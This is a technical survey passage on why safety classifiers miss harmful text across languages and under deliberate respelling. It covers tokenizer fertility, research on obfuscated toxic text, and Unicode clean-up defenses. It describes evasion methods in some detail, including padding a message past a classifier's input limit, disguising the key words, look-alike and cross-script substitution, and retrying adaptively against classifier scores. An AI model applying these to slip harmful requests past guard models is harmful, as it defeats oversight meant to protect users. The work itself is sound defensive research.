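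A user might write a 300-word message with 200 words of harmless background followed by a harmful request. At a fertility of 1.3 tokens per word, the message is 390 tokens long and fits within the classifier's input limit. At a fertility of 4, it is 1,200 tokens long and the classifier never receives the request, so changing its threshold cannot help. The assistant still receives the whole message because it typically accepts far longer inputs.

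Some classifiers have even tighter input limits. In *Parallel Tokenizers*, Al Kautsar and Koto (2025) trained hate-speech classifiers on inputs of at most 128 tokens. An ordinary multilingual tokenizer needed 2.61 tokens per word in Tigrinya, so 128 tokens covered about 49 words. Their own tokenizer needed 1.83, which raised that to about 70 words.

An operator can avoid truncation by splitting a long message into windows and acting on the highest score, but each window adds another chance of a false alarm, as happens with streaming classifiers. If each window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 1,200-token message that needs three windows would have about a 3% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% for its English version, which would fit in one window.

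Truncation affects only long messages, so it can't explain why a classifier misses a harmful request of one sentence. Any effect of fertility on such a request must come from how the tokenizer splits words.

### Evidence that links fertility to worse results

Lundin and colleagues tested language models on multiple-choice exam questions in 16 African languages. For each combination of ten models and five subjects, they fitted a line predicting accuracy in each language from the tokenizer's fertility. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 cases. Each extra token per word was associated with a drop of 18.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics, but 0.2 points for DeepSeek R1 on global facts.

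This is weaker evidence than 50 out of 50 suggests. Only 24 of the slopes were statistically significant, and only 12 were after correcting for the number of tests. The 50 results also aren't independent, because they all use the same languages. If models have seen little text in a few high-fertility languages, those languages can make every slope negative. Lundin and colleagues warn that fertility "is confounded with training-data availability" and that they did not separate the two.

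Other research has found that fertility does not reliably predict how well a language model performs. Meister cites a 2024 study by Ali and colleagues that found this by training models that differed only in their tokenizers. In Meister's own experiments, the link between fertility and performance changed direction when she included languages the models had not been trained on.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily six models agree with a user's opinion in 38 languages. For each prompt, the researchers supplied two fixed replies, one that endorses the user's view and one that disagrees or refuses, and recorded which one the model gave a higher probability per token. On average, the endorsement scored higher 27% of the time in languages with plenty of training text and 48% of the time in five languages almost absent from instruction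 training. The increase was about as large for dangerous topics as for neutral ones. In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, the endorsement rate rose with tokenizer fertility.

Shah and colleagues describe their results as "causal evidence", pointing to Sarvam-M and Gemma 3. These models have tokenizers suited to Indian scripts, and they endorsed users' views at most slightly more often in the less-resourced languages they were built to support. But their developers also trained them on more text in those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the data.

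The measurements also have problems. The study defines fertility as tokens per space-separated word, but its five languages include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which don't separate words with spaces. The 48% figure is also close to the 50% that a model would reach by choosing between the two replies at random, so part of the rise may reflect poor comprehension. However, some models endorsed harmful prompts more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

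### Separating fertility from scarce data

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model from educational testing to separate several possible causes. They collected 1.9 million replies to harmful prompts in ten languages from 61 configurations of commercial models, counting the same model at different sampling settings as separate configurations. The probability of a safe reply is:

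*P*(safe) = σ(*α*ᵢ[(*θ*ⱼ + *δ*ⱼₗ) − (*β*ᵢ + *γ*ₗ + *τ*ᵢₗ)])

The function σ converts the result into a probability. For assistant *j*, *θ* is its general robustness and *δ* is the adjustment for language *l*. The other three terms describe difficulty: *β* for prompt *i* in English, *γ* for the language as a whole, and *τ* for anything that makes this prompt unusually hard in this language. The factor *α* sets how sharply a prompt separates safer assistants from less safe ones.

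Suppose *α* = 1, *θ* = 2, *β* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0. In English, where *γ* and *τ* are 0 by definition, the chance of a safe reply is σ(1.5) = 82%. In a language with *γ* = 0.5, it falls to 73% for every such prompt. A badly translated prompt might also have *τ* = 1, which would lower the chance to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.011) between *τ* and how much longer a prompt was in tokens than its English version, so fertility doesn't seem to explain why particular prompts fail in particular languages. But a tokenizer that splits nearly every Swahili word would make all Swahili prompts harder. That effect would appear in *γ* or *δ*, so the correlation with *τ* doesn't test for it.

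Another result is stronger evidence against fertility as the main cause. English has the lowest fertility of any language in Ovcharov's comparison, yet 22 of the 61 configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English. They include all 16 configurations of Grok, which together gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in other languages because it didn't understand the requests, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies. Training can evidently outweigh any harm from splitting, at least in assistants, but the study did not test classifiers.

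*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-32B's activations that separates the model's normal behavior as an assistant from playing a role. Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted this direction separately in 31 languages and compared each one with the English version. Similarity, where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. As fertility rose, similarity fell and the direction became shorter, which means the two kinds of behavior were closer together in the activations.

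The researchers then ran a regression on fertility and each language's share of web pages, a stand-in for training data. They measured fertility in tokens per character, which avoids the problem with Thai and Burmese. Fertility no longer predicted the length of the direction, but it still predicted similarity to English, nearly as strongly as web share did (coefficients of −0.43 for fertility and 0.49 for web share).

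The remaining effect could be a real consequence of splitting, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Web share is only a rough measure of the training data Qwen's developers used, and fertility also reflects that data, so it may pick up differences that web share misses. The method also averages activations over all tokens, so many uninformative fragments could lower the similarity without changing how the model behaves. Yoo and colleagues studied an assistant's behavior, and their result may not apply to a classifier's ability to recognize harm.

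Changing the tokenizer while keeping the data fixed is a better test. Regmi and colleagues did this with three small language models, scored by the number of bits needed to predict each byte of unseen Nepali text (lower is better). After training on the same number of tokens, the model with the old pre-splitting rule scored 0.4080 and the one with the repaired rule scored 0.3899. The second model's tokens were longer, so it had trained on more text. A third model, which used the old rule but trained on as much text as the second, scored 0.3925 and took 59% more computation. The extra text thus closed about 86% of the gap. The remaining difference is small, and the team trained each model only once, so it could be due to chance.

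Romanizing a Bangla message changes its token count and replaces familiar spellings with less familiar ones, while the language and meaning stay the same. If splitting were the main cause of missed harm, romanization should help whenever it lowers the token count. It probably does lower the count with tokenizers that use the old rule, which imposes a minimum of 4.65 tokens per word in Bengali script and no such minimum in Latin letters. However, the six language models in *BanglaShield* missed more harm on average in romanized text. This result doesn't support the claim that splitting is the main cause, but it doesn't refute it either, because the unfamiliar spellings may also have led to misses. A proper test would need token counts for both versions of each message.

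The clearest evidence that splitting alone does damage comes from experiments that change how the text is split but not the text itself, such as Ghosh and Jyothi's random splits in 27 languages. These experiments may exaggerate the effect, because the models had learned from normal splits, whereas a model trained on Nepali has always received Nepali in small pieces. Anyone with access to a guard model could run the same experiment on harmful messages in standard spelling and count how many more it misses than with normal splits.

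### Fairer tokenizers

The simplest remedy for scripts affected by the pre-splitting rule is to change the rule. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* proposes two others, both of which reduced premiums: choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language, and letting merges cross spaces so that a common phrase can become one token.

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed how BPE chooses its merges. Before each merge, their algorithm finds the language that the tokenizer currently compresses worst:

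*ℓ*\* = argmin over *ℓ* of CR(*ℓ*)

CR is the amount of text per token. The algorithm finds the language with the lowest CR, merges the most frequent pair in that language's training text, and applies the merge to all languages. If a line of parallel text takes 60 tokens in Bengali and 25 in English, the next merge comes from Bengali. A small parallel collection is enough for the comparison, and the merges can come from ordinary text. The comparison needs parallel text because measuring text in bytes would be misleading. Bengali uses more bytes per character than English, so a Bengali text could seem well compressed per token and still need many tokens.

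This reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 with 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000. Average fertility rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08, so the method mainly redistributed tokens between languages. Foroutan and colleagues also trained language models with 3 billion parameters to test the effect on performance. They used a hybrid version that makes half of its merges in the ordinary way. Scores rose in 14 of 22 languages and fell in 6, mostly by less than the margin of error. Some scores were too close to chance to show an effect. In Bengali, for example, the model with ordinary BPE scored 24.95%, where guessing would give 25%. None of the twelve benchmarks measured the detection of harmful text.

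Al Kautsar and Koto's experiment comes closest to a test on safety classification. They built a separate tokenizer for each of 13 languages, most of them African or Indonesian, and gave words with the same meaning the same token number, so that "eat" and its Hausa equivalent share an embedding. Average fertility was 1.57, compared with 1.89 for a shared tokenizer. They then trained encoders from scratch with each tokenizer design and tested them on hate speech in African languages.

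| Training data | F1, shared tokenizer | F1, parallel tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 69.61 | 69.80 |
| 10% of examples | 59.80 | 60.17 |
| 1% of examples | 44.70 | 46.73 |
| No examples in the tested language | 37.27 | 40.67 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The larger gain in the last row probably comes more from the shared embeddings than from the lower fertility, because a classifier that learns a hateful word in one language can apply what it learned to the word with the same token number in another. When Al Kautsar and Koto started from an existing multilingual encoder instead, the parallel design scored slightly lower than the shared one (70.1 against 71.3). F1 also doesn't show whether the classifiers missed less hate speech or raised fewer false alarms.

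So neither experiment shows that a fairer tokenizer reduces missed harm. The parallel design would also be awkward for much everyday writing, because the system must identify a message's language before choosing a tokenizer. In a sentiment test on languages outside the training set, which had no matching tokenizer, the shared design did better when training data was plentiful. A message that mixes Hausa and English would raise a similar problem, because any tokenizer the system chose would suit only some of the words.

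## Deliberate character changes and their measured effect

People who mix Hausa and English usually write the same way whether or not a classifier checks their messages, so average accuracy on respelled text is a fair measure for them. Someone trying to hide a word can choose a spelling to evade the classifier and try another if it fails, so the same average can greatly overstate how well the classifier catches deliberate evasion.

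### The problem stated formally

Let *x* be a harmful message that the classifier flags in standard spelling, and let *A*(*x*) be the set of respellings open to the adversary. The system flags a text when its score *s* reaches the threshold *τ*, so the adversary succeeds if

min over *x′* ∈ *A*(*x*) of *s*(*x′*) < *τ*

A single respelling that scores below the threshold is enough to evade the classifier, so a claim that the classifier is robust means little without a definition of *A*(*x*).

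A common measure of character changes is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Stupid" and "stoopid" are two edits apart, one replacement and one insertion. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) requires a classifier to give the right label for every text within *k* edits of the original. With 60 possible characters, a 100-character message has 5,900 replacements, 100 deletions and 6,060 insertions, so about 12,000 variants are one edit away and tens of millions are two edits away.

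Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate a guarantee instead of testing every possible edit. If the correct label's score beats the runner-up by a margin *m*, and a single edit can change that margin by at most *G*, the decision holds for at least ⌊*m*/*G*⌋ edits. With a margin of 2.4 and a limit of 1, for example, no two edits can reverse it. On a news-topic task, their classifier was provably correct for 38.80% of texts after any one edit and 13.93% after any two. The true figures may be higher because the calculation is conservative. The method applies to a simpler kind of network than the transformers in most guard models, so it cannot certify those models as they stand.

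Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a change alters meaning. One edit turns "garbage" into "garage", while "stuuuuupid" is four edits from "stupid" and still easy to read. A fair test therefore has to check what readers understand. *TaeBench* (2024) started with 940,000 machine-generated variants of toxic texts and kept 264,000 after checking, among other things, that each one read naturally and was still toxic. Counting texts that were no longer toxic as misses would have made the classifiers look weaker than they were.

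The result also depends on what the adversary can observe. An adversary who sees the classifier's scores can tell when a respelling comes close to passing, and so learns more from each attempt than one who sees only whether the message went through. But hiding the scores may protect a classifier less than expected, because people can evidently guess which words it relies on. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked people which words in a post they would disguise. Changing those words did almost as much damage as an attack with full access to the model, and much more than changing words without regard to their importance.

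### Disguises by sight and by sound

*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) divides the methods for altering toxic text into those designed around a model and those based on features of a language. The second group varies with the writing system. In English comments, people capitalize part of a word, hyphenate it, repeat letters or swap in letters that sound similar. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) sets out rules for Korean and uses them to disguise both neutral and toxic sentences. In Chinese, writers can suggest a word without writing it by using the pronunciation of its characters or, in many cases, their visible parts.

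In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) studied how people use similar sounds to disguise offensive language in Chinese. They used 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them offensive, in which writers had replaced characters with similar-sounding characters, Latin letters, digits or a mixture. In the harmless comments, these replacements were mostly wordplay or typing errors.

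The seven language models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, missed 104 to 145 of the 250 offensive comments and flagged 6 to 38 of the 250 harmless ones. The hardest comments to detect were those that substituted another Chinese character. Qwen 2.5 72B scored an F1 of 0.57 on these, compared with 0.89 on those that used Latin letters. One comment literally means "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds like the Chinese for "This idiot has gone crazy". It contains no unusual characters, so a filter that looks for them would also miss it.

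The dataset has no standard-spelling versions of the comments, so it can't show how many misses the disguised spelling caused. Some comments might have been hard to judge in any spelling.

### Machine-made and human-written changes

Most tests use computer-generated respellings. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for Polish guard models, applies between 1 and 20 random changes to each sentence, including typos, altered diacritics and scanning-software errors. This imitates accidental noise reasonably well, but a person hiding an insult is likely to change only one or two words. Aggarwal and Zesch argue that altering every word probably overestimates the danger, while altering single words at random probably underestimates it.

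Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected spellings that people had actually used. They took 18.3 million texts from nine datasets likely to contain offensive language, including comments from Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites. Their program, ANTHRO, grouped words that sound alike and differ by only a few characters. It found more than 600,000 variants, mostly of inoffensive words.

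The researchers then checked how many of each method's altered offensive words appeared in real comments. On Reddit, 82.4% of ANTHRO's variants each appeared in comments from at least 50 users, compared with 51.6% for a program that imitates typos. In a collection of 34 million news comments, the shares were 55.7% and 7.1%. For two programs that mainly substitute accented or look-alike characters, the share was at most 3.2% in either place. ANTHRO had an advantage because its variants came from Reddit and news comments. Still, tests built on look-alike characters covered little of what English-speaking commenters were writing.

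Readers who compared pairs of altered texts also judged that ANTHRO's preserved the meaning better and looked more like human writing. For example, they accepted "faiilure" as a plausible typo, but not "faioure".

The NoisyHate dataset followed a year later. *NoisyHate* (2023) notes that people who post toxic comments can still get past detection systems by changing how words are spelled. The dataset contains respellings that people had used online, verified by human reviewers. In the later version, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) report that these respellings have different characteristics from those in earlier machine-made datasets. They also used the dataset for a first test of programs that restore standard spelling.

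Newer classifiers also have trouble with informal text. The guard model that Oblakov and colleagues released in September 2026 missed 30.7% of harmful Russian requests after they were rewritten informally, a change absent from its training. Of the changes tested, this one caused the most misses and was the closest to how people ordinarily write. The model missed 13.6% of harmful requests when the capitalization was random. Across all altered requests, it flagged 13.9% of the harmless ones.

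### SinoGlyphBench: the same message with and without changes

In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most carefully controlled of these tests. They took 980 items from three Chinese datasets, including the comments collected by Guo and colleagues, and altered them in two ways. Decomposition writes a character as its visible parts, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces one or more parts with similar-looking symbols from another script, such as Japanese katakana.

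To check that people could still read the results, two annotators tried to identify the original character behind each of 572 altered forms, without any context. They were right 99.13% of the time (99.08% for decomposed forms and 100% for cross-script forms), and at least one of them recognized every form. Those percentages imply that only about 30 of the forms were cross-script, so the result for that kind comes from a small sample. Recognizing a single altered character is also easier than reading a message full of them, although a whole message provides context.

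Twelve language models then assigned each text one of four labels: hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (other attacks), benign or context-dependent. The first two labels count as harmful. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but no dedicated guard models. Wang and colleagues compared each answer with the same model's answer to the unaltered text, under the same instructions and in the same medium, which gave 176,916 paired evaluations.

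The false-negative rate rose by 6.1 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 4.7. The false-negative rate rose more for abusive messages (7.5 points) than for hostile ones (5.6).

Four-way accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, even though the models kept just 75.7% of their originally correct decisions, because many other answers changed from wrong to right. The results for each label imply that accuracy fell from about 50.3% to 45.3%. Newly wrong decisions lowered it by about 12 points, while newly correct ones raised it by about 7. An operator who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss more than half of the lost decisions.

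The low starting accuracy is partly due to uncertain labels. Before the annotators settled their differences, their agreement on the four labels was only 0.333, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original writers had also disguised parts of some "unaltered" texts, so the results measure the effect of additional changes, and the total effect of disguise could be larger.

### Changing the insult or the words around it

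Wang and colleagues marked the words that determine each label, such as an insult or the name of the group under attack, and called them semantic anchors. They then altered only the anchors, only the background, or both.

| Characters changed | Fall in accuracy | Correct decisions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

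Changing the anchors did more damage than changing the background. To check that this was not just because the anchors contained more alterable characters, the researchers selected 157 items in which the two regions had equal numbers of them. Across matched conditions, changing the anchors lowered accuracy by 2.0 points more than changing the background did, and by 1.8 points more after adjusting for the share of characters changed. Position clearly matters, which agrees with Aggarwal and Zesch's finding that people who choose which words to disguise do nearly as much damage as a full-access attack.

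However, the models still lost 18.4% of their correct decisions when only the background changed. False positives rose almost as much with background changes (4.8 points) as with anchor changes (5.1), perhaps because the models associate strange writing with bad intent wherever it appears. False negatives rose by 12.5 points when both regions changed, but by about 3 points on average when only one did. The models seem to use whichever region is intact to interpret the altered one.

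### Reading, recovery and judgment

Each model had to copy the text exactly as it appeared, write out the author's intended message, and then choose a label. Wang and colleagues used these answers to find the stage where each response first went wrong.

| First mismatch | Share of responses to altered text |
|---|---|
| Reading: the copy differs from what was shown | 24.8% |
| Recovery: the intended message is wrong | 12.0% |
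| Judgment: the message is right, the label is wrong | 32.8% |
| None | 30.4% |

The shares of reading and judgment errors depend on how closely a copy must match the text. Under the strictest rule tested, reading errors rose to 33.8% and judgment errors fell to 26.5%. A reading error doesn't always lead to a wrong label. The models chose the right label about 45% of the time, but only 30.4% of responses were right at every stage.

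Judgment errors are the largest group, but the altered characters did not cause all of them. The models disagreed with the reference labels on about half of the unaltered texts, and many of those disagreements would have remained after the change. The breakdown shows where errors appear in the answers, not necessarily where the altered characters caused them.

One version of the instructions warned the models that the text might be deliberately disguised, listed the forms a disguise can take, and added that disguise is not itself a violation. On the balanced set of 157 items, the warning raised the share of correct decisions that the models kept by only 1.0 point for decomposition (to 84.6%) and 1.4 points for cross-script substitution (to 77.6%). The warning can prompt a model to look for a hidden message, but the model still has to decode the characters and apply the right policy to the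 message.

The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. This table gives the percentage of correct decisions that each of several models kept when both anchors and background changed.

| Model | Decomposition | Cross-script | Cross-script, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1 | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2 | 76.9 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.6 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
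| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.2 | 48.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9 | 43.3 | 53.5 |

The warning helped GPT-5.4 mini considerably and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse. Gemini had little room to improve, and its results show that a language model can handle these disguises. Size doesn't explain the ranking. Intern-S1-Pro has a trillion parameters and did worst, while its 35-billion-parameter relative Intern-S2 Preview kept 66.3% under cross-script substitution without a warning.

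Showing the text as an image to the ten models that accept images raised the average share of correct decisions kept from about 76% to 80.7% for cross-script substitution, but lowered it from about 83% to 78.1% for decomposition. In text form, a katakana symbol reaches the model as a token unrelated to the Chinese part it resembles, while an image preserves the resemblance. But the model also has to transcribe the image correctly, and the separated parts of a decomposed character are easy to misread. Changing the font improved some of the two Intern models' results and worsened others.

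More specific help also had mixed effects. Giving the Intern models examples of altered characters along with the warning worked less well than the warning alone. In the test by Guo and colleagues, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its misses from 141 to 157, because it reasoned about the literal meaning. Giving it each comment's pronunciation in Latin letters, which supplied the clue that the disguise depended on, reduced the misses to 125, still half of the offensive comments.

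### Fixed tests and adversaries who adapt

An average miss rate does not show how many messages an adversary could get through, because the adversary needs only one successful respelling of each. Suppose a test contains ten harmful messages with ten respellings each, and the classifier misses 10 of the 100 texts, a miss rate of 10%. The adversary can get only one message through if all ten misses are respellings of that message, but can get all ten through if each has one respelling that passes.

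Le and colleagues found a wide gap between random changes and changes chosen for their effect on the classifier when they tested Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, on 200 toxic texts. They reported its "precision", which is presumably the share of texts it caught, since none were harmless. This fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they randomly altered a quarter of each text, and to 0.82 when they altered half. With chosen changes, it fell to 0.12. Testing only random changes would therefore have made the service look moderately robust. Some of the difference is due to a larger set of respellings, because the chosen changes could also include machine-made typos.

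Fixed tests also lose value as developers train on the changes they contain. The resulting improvement can be narrow. Oblakov and colleagues trained an earlier version of their guard model on text typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but their conversion rule for training treated a few Cyrillic letters differently from the rule for testing. That version missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test. After the team aligned the two rules and rebalanced the altered training examples, a later version missed 12.5%. The two versions differ in other ways, so the mismatch may not account for the whole improvement. The lower rate is for a layout the model was trained on, and may not apply to other variations.

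SinoGlyphBench also uses a fixed set of altered characters, prepared in advance and not adjusted to any model's answers. This makes the comparison between models fair but leaves out an adversary's ability to learn from those answers. The share of harmful items for which at least one altered version went undetected would be closer to the adversary's success rate, and it cannot be lower than the average miss rate. Even that share would be a lower limit for an adversary free to invent new forms.

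In an adaptive test, the tester can revise a respelling after each classifier verdict, and readers check that the meaning is preserved. The result should be reported with the number of attempts allowed per message, since allowing more attempts can only increase the share of messages that get through.

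## Unicode clean-up and filters for unusual text

Extra attempts help an adversary only if each one gives the classifier different text to score. Unicode clean-up, the rule-based replacement or removal of characters before classification, tries to turn many spellings of a message into one. If *c* is the clean-up and *x′* a respelling, the system flags the message when

*s*(*c*(*x′*)) ≥ *τ*

If *c* turned every respelling back into the original message, each would get the original's score, and trying more respellings would not help. Real rules reverse only some kinds of change, and nearly all of the rules also damage some text that nobody disguised.

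### Normalization forms

Unicode often has more than one way to encode the same letter. "Ç" can be a single character, or a "C" followed by a separate cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines standard ways to remove such differences. One of these, NFC, splits each character into its parts, puts any accents and other marks in a fixed order, and recombines the parts where a single character exists for them. Both versions of "Ç" come out the same. NFC is the safest of the clean-up rules because the encodings it merges should look identical on screen.

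NFKC goes further and replaces variant forms of characters, such as circled digits and the "ﬁ" ligature, with ordinary ones. This converts most decorative alphabets to plain letters, but it can also change the meaning of a text. NFKC turns "10⁵" into "105" and "2¼ cups" into "21⁄4 cups", which could matter in a question about a dose. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

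Neither form changes text made up only of basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so "st*pid" stays the same. Both forms also keep the Cyrillic "а" distinct from the Latin "a".

When a reply is streamed in pieces, an accent at the start of one piece may belong to the letter at the end of the previous piece, so joining two normalized pieces can produce text that is not normalized. A program that cleans a reply as it arrives has to recheck the characters around each join.

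### Invisible characters

NFKC also leaves most invisible characters in place, including the soft hyphen. A simple remedy is to delete every character that Unicode classes as "format". This restores the word "stupid" when a soft hyphen has been inserted in it, but some languages need format characters for correct spelling.

In the Persian word نامه‌ای ("a letter"), an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner stops two letters from connecting. Removing it changes the word to نامهای ("names of"). A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the same character. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka looks wrong without a zero-width joiner, which has the opposite effect. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) adds that many emoji are sequences held together by joiners, and recommends removing specific suspicious patterns instead of whole categories of characters.

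The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) describes one way to do this for account names and similar identifiers. It allows a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, and either a joiner or a non-joiner after the sign that removes a consonant's vowel in many Indic scripts. A joiner inside "stupid" meets neither condition, so a program could delete it and leave the Persian word unchanged. Emoji would need their own exception. The conditions also let some disguises through. In Tamil, for example, most of the sequences they allow look the same with or without the joiner.

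### Look-alikes

The same standard includes a table of look-alikes, which maps each character to a representative of its visual group. To compare two texts, a program computes a "skeleton" of each in four steps:

1. Split characters into their parts, as in the first step of NFC.
2. Delete characters that are normally invisible.
3. Replace each remaining character with its representative from the table.
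4. Repeat the first step.

Two texts are look-alikes if their skeletons match. The method finds that "banana" with a Cyrillic "а" looks like "banana" in Latin letters.

A skeleton is meant for comparison and makes poor input for a classifier. The table maps the digit 1 to "l", 0 to "O" and "m" to "rn", so "10 miles" becomes "lO rniles". The Consortium says that nobody should use skeletons to normalize text. A clean-up program therefore needs a smaller table, usually one that maps Cyrillic and Greek letters to Latin ones.

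Even that table would corrupt ordinary Russian. It would turn "сор" ("litter"), whose three Cyrillic letters all have Latin look-alikes, into the English word "cop". One safeguard is to apply the table only to words that mix scripts. The Consortium's test lists the scripts in which each character of a word occurs and classes the word as mixed if no script is common to all of them. Digits count as part of every script, so "idi0t" passes as an ordinary Latin word.

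This safeguard catches some legitimate words and misses some disguised ones. Names such as "Toys-Я-Us" and "Ωmega" mix scripts on purpose. So does the everyday Russian "PDF-файл" ("PDF file"), where the rule would put a Latin "a" into a Russian word and create the problem it is meant to fix. A word spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, however, passes the test. The safeguard could instead flag every word that could be a look-alike of a word in another script, but the Consortium expects this to catch many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words. A table of single characters also cannot rejoin a Chinese character that someone has split into its parts.

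The order of the steps also matters. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, by the developer paultendo, counts about 1,400 characters that the Consortium's table maps to Latin letters. NFKC handles about 766 of them and leaves 613 unchanged. For the other 31, NFKC and the table give different results. For example, the old long s (ſ) looks like an "f" but means "s", so the table maps it to "f" and NFKC maps it to "s". As a result, "ſtupid" becomes "stupid" if NFKC runs first and "ftupid" if the table is applied first.

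*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated text, gives a full clean-up sequence: replace look-alike characters, simplify quotation marks and dashes, remove accents, delete format characters, and collapse extra spaces. Removing accents may be acceptable in English, but in Hindi a rule that deleted all marks would remove most of the written vowels. The researchers originally cleaned both the training data and the text to be classified. They stopped cleaning the training data because doing so removed altered examples that the detector could have learned from.

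### Spaces, repeats and digits

Spaces, repeated letters and digits are ordinary characters used in unusual places, so Unicode has no rule for them and developers write their own.

| Rule | Repairs | Fails on | Ordinary text it damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join single letters separated by spaces | "s t u p i d" | "stu pid" | Polish "i w domu" ("and at home") becomes "iw domu" |
| Shorten repeated letters to one | "stuuupid" | "stoopid", which becomes "stopid" | "good" becomes "god" |
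| Shorten three or more repeats to two | "goood" | "stuuupid", which becomes "stuupid" | German "Schifffahrt" ("shipping") loses an "f" |
| Turn digits into similar-looking letters | "idi0t" | "gr8", where the digit stands for a sound | Arabizi "mar7aba" ("hello") becomes "martaba" |

Exceptions prevent some of the damage. If the first rule requires at least three single letters in a row, it leaves the Polish phrase unchanged. It still joins separate words, so "s o f u n n y" becomes "sofunny". An exception for numbers protects "1000" but not "mp3". The same digit can also stand for different letters. The "1" stands for "i" in "b1g" and for "l" in "b1ack", so a rule that always replaces "1" with the same letter gets at least one of them wrong.

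### Clean-up in front of a Polish classifier

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much such rules help a safety classifier. Baszta is a Polish encoder with 124 million parameters that separately detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It initially recognized only 41% of the hateful messages with inserted spaces in HateCheck-PL, a Polish test suite. The team then added a clean-up program that replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, rejoins spaced letters, shortens repeats and turns digits back into letters. The program leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

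They tested it on 520 harmful prompts, each altered in six ways. The table gives macro F1 (the average F1 score across the five categories, from 0 to 1) and the share of category verdicts that differ from those on the unaltered prompts. Macro F1 on the unaltered prompts was 0.496.

| Change | Macro F1, no clean-up | Macro F1, clean-up | Verdicts changed, no clean-up | Verdicts changed, clean-up |
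|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Letter-number swaps | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Stripped diacritics | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| *Average* | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

Clean-up recovered about three quarters of the average loss without retraining. It helped most with repeated characters and inserted spaces, neither of which was used in Baszta's training. It had little to restore for look-alikes because the classifier had already learned to handle them. With the heavy combination, clean-up recovered only about half of the loss.

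Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop". Their rules reverse changes that they made themselves, so the rules were likely to fit. The classifier had also been trained on three of the six changes (look-alikes, letter-number swaps and stripped diacritics). The results therefore show that clean-up works on known kinds of change, but not that it would stop somebody who studies the rules and tries something else.

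The clean-up program is designed not to restore stripped diacritics. Polish "sąd" ("court") without its diacritic is "sad", which is also the word for "orchard". Restoring the right word would take word-level repair that uses the rest of the sentence, because a character rule can't distinguish the two. The loss is small, because the classifier handles text without diacritics nearly as well as text with them.

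The scores are also less precise than three decimals suggest. Only four of the 520 prompts count as vulgar, but that category makes up a fifth of macro F1. More importantly, the set contains no harmless prompts, so the test can't show whether the rules make Baszta block more harmless text. HateCheck-PL has both hateful and harmless examples, and other people designed its altered spellings. Rerunning it with the clean-up would have been a more independent test.

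### Counting characters per token

Another approach leaves the text as it is and flags it for looking unusual. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, use the fact that BPE tokenizers split unfamiliar text into short pieces. Their filter calculates

CPT(*x*) = characters in *x* / tokens in *x*

and flags the text if the result is below a threshold. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits a 613-character passage from a speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher replaces each letter, the passage has 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The calculation costs almost nothing, because a language model has to tokenize its input anyway.

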